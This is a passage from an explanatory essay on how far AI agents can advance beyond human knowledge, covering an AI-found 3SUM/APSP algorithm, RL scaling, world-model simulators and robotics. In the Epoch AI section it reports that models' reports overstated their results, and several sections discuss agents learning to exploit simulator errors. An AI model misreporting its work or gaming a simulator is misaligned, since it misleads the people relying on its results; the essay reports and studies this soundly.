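A second result needed much less human guidance. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n² for a list of n numbers. The textbook method for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points takes time proportional to n³. Decades of work had produced only slight improvements, and many computer scientists assumed no method could lower either exponent.

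In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, the 3SUM improvement saves about 1% of the time before overheads, so it is not yet practical. The result matters because it refutes two assumptions that researchers had used to argue that many other problems are hard.

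An Anthropic employee asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead found the algorithm, which undermines the assumption behind those constructions. It wrote 16 million tokens without any human input, about one eight-thousandth as many as OpenAI's agents wrote on Navier–Stokes. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the algorithm.

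The algorithm is a shortcut for multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a website's users have each ticked some hobbies on a short list, and someone wants to know how many hobbies certain pairs of users share. One can compare those pairs one at a time, or use a fast multiplication method that computes the answer for every pair at once. The new algorithm is faster than both when the list is short enough and the wanted pairs are a small share of the total. Computer scientists had already proved that a faster way to answer such questions would also speed up 3SUM and shortest paths, and had mostly taken those proofs as evidence that the questions about pairs were hard.

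Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, explain where the savings come from. The original algorithm is built from an identity with ten multiplications that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Karingula and Lovett use a smaller version, which computes a sum of two products with seven multiplications instead of the obvious two. This still saves work because six of the seven are shared with other pairs, and every 100 pairs need at most 7.4 of these shared multiplications in total. The seventh is used for only one pair, so the algorithm can skip it when that pair's result isn't requested. Repeating this on smaller and smaller pieces of the tables saves enough to lower the exponents.

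### New concepts or new combinations

According to Karingula and Lovett, the 3SUM result contains one central new idea, which is to exploit the fact that only a few of the outputs are wanted. Schönhage's identity, the multiplication method built on it and most of the links to other problems were already known. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed, but the model found what made the approach work. In the Navier–Stokes proof, the agents also used a known strategy and supplied its missing step.

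We can also judge how new an idea is by how long experts take to absorb it. Karingula and Lovett, who also used AI agents, had a simpler proof of the 3SUM result within the same month. They could work that fast because nearly everything in the original was familiar to them. Both results therefore fit the cautious version of the concept view, in which agents go far beyond people by using concepts people already have.

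The results are still significant, because experts had known the identity for 45 years and most human mathematics also consists of new combinations of known ideas. Even if there is a limit on the concepts a model can form, it can evidently still solve problems that defeated everyone who worked on them. The results don't show how much RL contributed, because neither account explains how the company trained its model.

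They do bear on Sutton's forecast. OpenAI switched to a further-trained version of its model during the project, but the agents shared their findings mostly by writing to each other, in 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes. In a four-day project, shared notes can apparently do much of what continual learning would do. Most of the NetHack models gained little from their notes, so notes may work best when a model already has the concepts needed to interpret them.

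### Whether a human starting point becomes a limit

In the position paper *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) forecast that human text will hold models back. They argue that training a model to predict text rewards it for learning shallow patterns. A model trained on examples such as "5 + 3 = 8" may learn that an equals sign follows the second number without learning to add. RL may then be unable to break these habits. They propose using RL from the beginning to teach a network to reason, and having it look up facts in a separate memory.

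The main experiment uses Go on a small 9 by 9 board. One agent learned by RL from scratch. Another first imitated games by the top 100 players and then improved through RL, with a penalty for departing from what it had imitated. The agent trained from scratch won 66% of games against the other when the penalty was mild and 92% when it was strict.

Han and colleagues concede that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both agents could end up equally good. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the penalty than against learning from people. A similar penalty made AlphaStar much stronger at StarCraft, probably because exploration is harder there. An agent can discover good play on a small Go board by itself, so a penalty that keeps it close to human games only restricts it, but it is very unlikely to discover how to run a StarCraft army by chance.

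Language is more like StarCraft in this respect. Han and colleagues accept that RL from scratch is infeasible with a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens, so they suggest starting with invented tasks that use only a few symbols and gradually adding more symbols. They had no such model to test.

Han and colleagues tested how well existing models could reason in unfamiliar settings by giving six of them simple exercises in two deliberately awkward programming languages, with the complete rules in the prompt. The models averaged 12% in one language and 29% in the other, although the same exercises are easy for them in Python. OpenAI's o1, which had extensive RL after ordinary pretraining, did best. Its lead suggests that later RL can repair some of the damage that Han and colleagues attribute to pretraining on text. All six models date from 2024, so they are a poor guide to what current models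 can do.

### Inventing a training method

Humans have well-developed concepts for AI research, and a program can measure its results, so the concept view seems to predict success there too. The research group Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although they ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

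One explanation is that the models lack a researcher's judgment about which ideas are worth trying. Another is that they had too few chances to test their ideas. An agent working on a proof can often discard a bad idea by reasoning alone, but an agent working on a training method has to train a network to see whether an idea helps. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computation for the Navier–Stokes project cost several million dollars, roughly a thousand times the amount spent running Epoch AI's models. OpenAI also used a stronger model, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

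Running more experiments would help separate these explanations. If the same models were still at 15% and 2% after a thousand times as many experiments, too few trials could not be the reason.

### What more RL costs

Toby Ord, who compared the information in pretraining and RL, also estimated how quickly models improve as companies spend more on RL. He combined OpenAI's published charts of its early reasoning models' results, mostly on a mathematics competition, with other researchers' estimates of the value of pretraining.

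| Improvement | Increase in thinking time needed | Increase in RL computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 80% on the competition | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| As much as from 100 times more pretraining | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Scaling up RL was cheap at first because companies had been using so little computation for it. If RL uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the computation used for pretraining. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount. In October 2025, Ord forecast that the cheap gains from RL were nearly over and that progress would increasingly depend on having models reason for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them.

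Ord first connected the poor scaling to the small amount of information in each reward, but that explanation is incomplete. If RL simply needed 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining to reach any given level, each further tenfold increase would still help as much as it does in pretraining. Something has to make RL more expensive as it goes on. Longer rollouts are one candidate. The responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sister model of DeepSeek-R1 that went straight from pretraining to RL, grew during training from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If each rollout is longer than the last by the same amount, the computation C for n rollouts is

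$$C \propto 1+2+\dots+n \approx \frac{n^2}{2}$$

so 100 times the computation pays for only 10 times as many rollouts. RL would then need a 10,000-fold increase to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining, which is a large part of the gap but leaves another factor of 100. A shortage of varied training tasks may account for some of the rest. Companies can fix that by making more tasks, in which case the poor scaling in Ord's charts would be partly temporary.

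The Navier–Stokes project partly fits Ord's forecast, because OpenAI used an enormous amount of computation on thinking about a single problem. But OpenAI also reports that its new model performed far better than earlier ones while still in training. Training was evidently still producing improvements, whether through RL or something else.

### Practicing inside a language model

For many tasks, carrying out the action is the most resource-intensive step. Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that this is now the bottleneck, since testing an idea can take days in machine learning and months in a laboratory.

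Slow rewards also interfere with RL directly. While an agent waits for the result of an action, updates based on other results keep changing its policy. The algorithm has to correct for this by dividing the action's new probability by its old one. If the probability starts at 0.5% and 100 updates each multiply it by 1.05, it rises to about 66%, and the correction is a factor of about 130. Common RL methods cut off corrections that large, so the agent may learn little or nothing from a result it waited days for.

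Yang's proposed remedy is a modern version of Dyna, in which agents would practice mostly in a learned world model and occasionally act in the real world. The real results would improve both the agent and the model. Sutton's agents learned a separate model for each maze, whereas Yang wants one general model for many tasks. This model would also predict the resources each action would use, so that an agent could try the least demanding actions first.

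For *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained a language model on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict, in text, what a terminal, website, phone or other tool would return after each action. The team then used RL to train a second language model in these simulated environments. They tested the resulting agent in real environments, which helps reveal whether it only learned to exploit the simulator.

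| Test | Before practice | After ordinary simulation | After simulation with special instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | 65.4 | 69.7 | – |
| QwenClawBench (similar tasks) | 47.9 | 55.0 | – |
| Tool Decathlon (32 applications) | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark (tasks with many tool calls) | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |

The special instructions described the hidden state of the environment, such as the contents of a database, and told the simulator when to return an error or hold back part of an answer. Without them, practice hardly helped on the last two tests. The team attributes this to the simulator having too little information about the environment to respond faithfully, which is consistent with the inaccuracy view. On the first two tests, using an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator improved the score by 1.3 points on one and not at all on the other, so training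 the simulator specifically to predict also mattered.

The results for web search fit that view less well. The simulator scored 38 out of 100 for search on the team's own accuracy test, its lowest score in any domain. Yet agents that practiced with simulated search reached 50.3% on real search tasks, compared with 45.6% for agents that practiced with a real search engine. The team had prompted the simulator to invent a consistent fictional world, such as one where 430 people had moved to Mars by 2030. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to learn to search. The simulator had to behave like a search engine here, but its facts didn't need to be true.

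The Qwen Team says it uses the simulator to create situations that are rare, or too risky to practice, in real environments, not to save money. It trained the simulator before the agents began to practice, so this part of the work lacks the step in Dyna where the agent's new experience corrects the model.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, take up that missing step and leave out the simulated practice. Their agent learns from rewards in real rollouts and also learns to predict what it will see after each action. Training minimizes the sum

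$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \left(1-\frac{\bar R}{R_{\max}}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}$$

where R̄ is the average reward for a group of attempts at the same task and R_max is the highest possible reward. If every attempt at the expense claim fails, the reward term has nothing to teach, but the prediction term has its full weight. The agent can still learn from the error messages. As its attempts begin to succeed, the weight on prediction shrinks. The method also gives less weight to text that nobody could predict, such as random product codes.

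With a small language model of 1.5 billion weights, this method raised the success rate from 70.0% to 77.9% on household tasks described in text, and from 60.6% to 68.6% on a simulated shopping site. With 7 billion weights, the gains were only 3 and 4 points, possibly because larger pretrained models already predict more of what their actions will do. The method still answers part of Sutton's complaint about language models, because during training the model changes when an action's result differs from what it predicted.

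### Robots

Robotics is a useful test of the idea that behavior takes little training once an agent has the concepts, because pretrained models already have many of the concepts involved. A model that understands images and text can recognize a mug, explain that it is fragile and list the steps for washing it. Yet in February 2026, Yang wrote that robots still couldn't do household chores reliably. If the idea is right, that unreliability needs an explanation.

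Part of the difficulty is how long physical practice takes. The Minecraft agent that started from human videos needed 1.3 million attempts to learn to make a diamond pickaxe. A robot that takes two minutes per attempt to load a dishwasher would need about five years to make that many, even if it never stopped or broke anything. Developers therefore rely heavily on training the robot's network to imitate recordings of people steering robots by remote control. Yang points out that such robots often fail in situations the recordings don't cover, and that expert demonstrations can cost much more to collect than records of which attempts succeeded.

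Developers can also train robots in hand-coded simulators, but these get details of appearance and physics wrong, so a policy that works in the simulator often fails on the real robot. Yang proposes replacing the simulators with networks that generate video of what a robot's camera would see after each movement. A second network would use the video to classify whether the robot succeeded. Image-editing software can add new objects to a scene to create new tasks.

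This is an argument about what should work, and the approach has an old problem. A robot trained on generated video could learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as the agent in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment did. For example, it could learn a grip that works only because the video network models friction incorrectly. The second network might not detect the error, because the video would look like a success. Dreamer 4's success in Minecraft after practicing in generated video is encouraging, but video often doesn't show what makes a real cup slip.

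Defenders of the concept view can reply that robots still lack the most important concepts, such as how a wet glass feels just before it slips, which people rarely write down. That is plausible, but if every failure counts as a missing concept, the view no longer predicts anything. Researchers could test it by giving a robot touch sensors, pretraining its network to predict their readings, and counting how many rewarded attempts it needs to learn a new chore. If the concept view is right, the robot should need few attempts.

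### What would raise or lower the ceiling

These are forecasts again, and each depends on a view that the evidence has not settled.

If concepts are the main constraint, the limit on what agents can do will rise as pretraining covers more of what skilled people do, including things they don't write down, and as software can check more kinds of work. The limit will be lower if RL can't build concepts missing from the human record. Further proofs in well-studied fields are weak evidence of whether it can. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that withholds language and familiar content, gives better evidence because agents get less help from what people have written.

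If inaccurate models are the constraint, progress will depend on how accurately a simulator can imitate an office or a kitchen, and on whether anyone can detect its errors before an agent exploits them. A clear warning sign would be an agent's results improving in the simulator while leveling off or getting worse in the real world.

Sutton's ceiling on agents' abilities would rise if agents could keep updating their weights as they work without forgetting what they had learned. It would disappear if agents could learn on the job well enough from written notes alone. A company could test whether notes are enough by having the same agent process its expense claims for a year and checking whether in December it still makes the mistakes it made in January. Sutton also makes a stronger forecast, that agents built without human data will overtake the rest. For that to happen, an agent from a laboratory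 such as Oak Lab would first have to do well in a rich domain.

The view that agents need structured concepts gives the most reason to hope that future agents will need little practice. Programs that language models write, test and repair, such as Pinductor's, can already model a small grid world from a few recordings. Agents that rely on such programs would remain limited if the method fails in places that don't divide neatly into objects and rules, and most kitchens may be like that. If it does work there, the expense of each practice attempt will matter much less, because an agent that can learn to use a new dishwasher in 20 attempts can practice on a real one.
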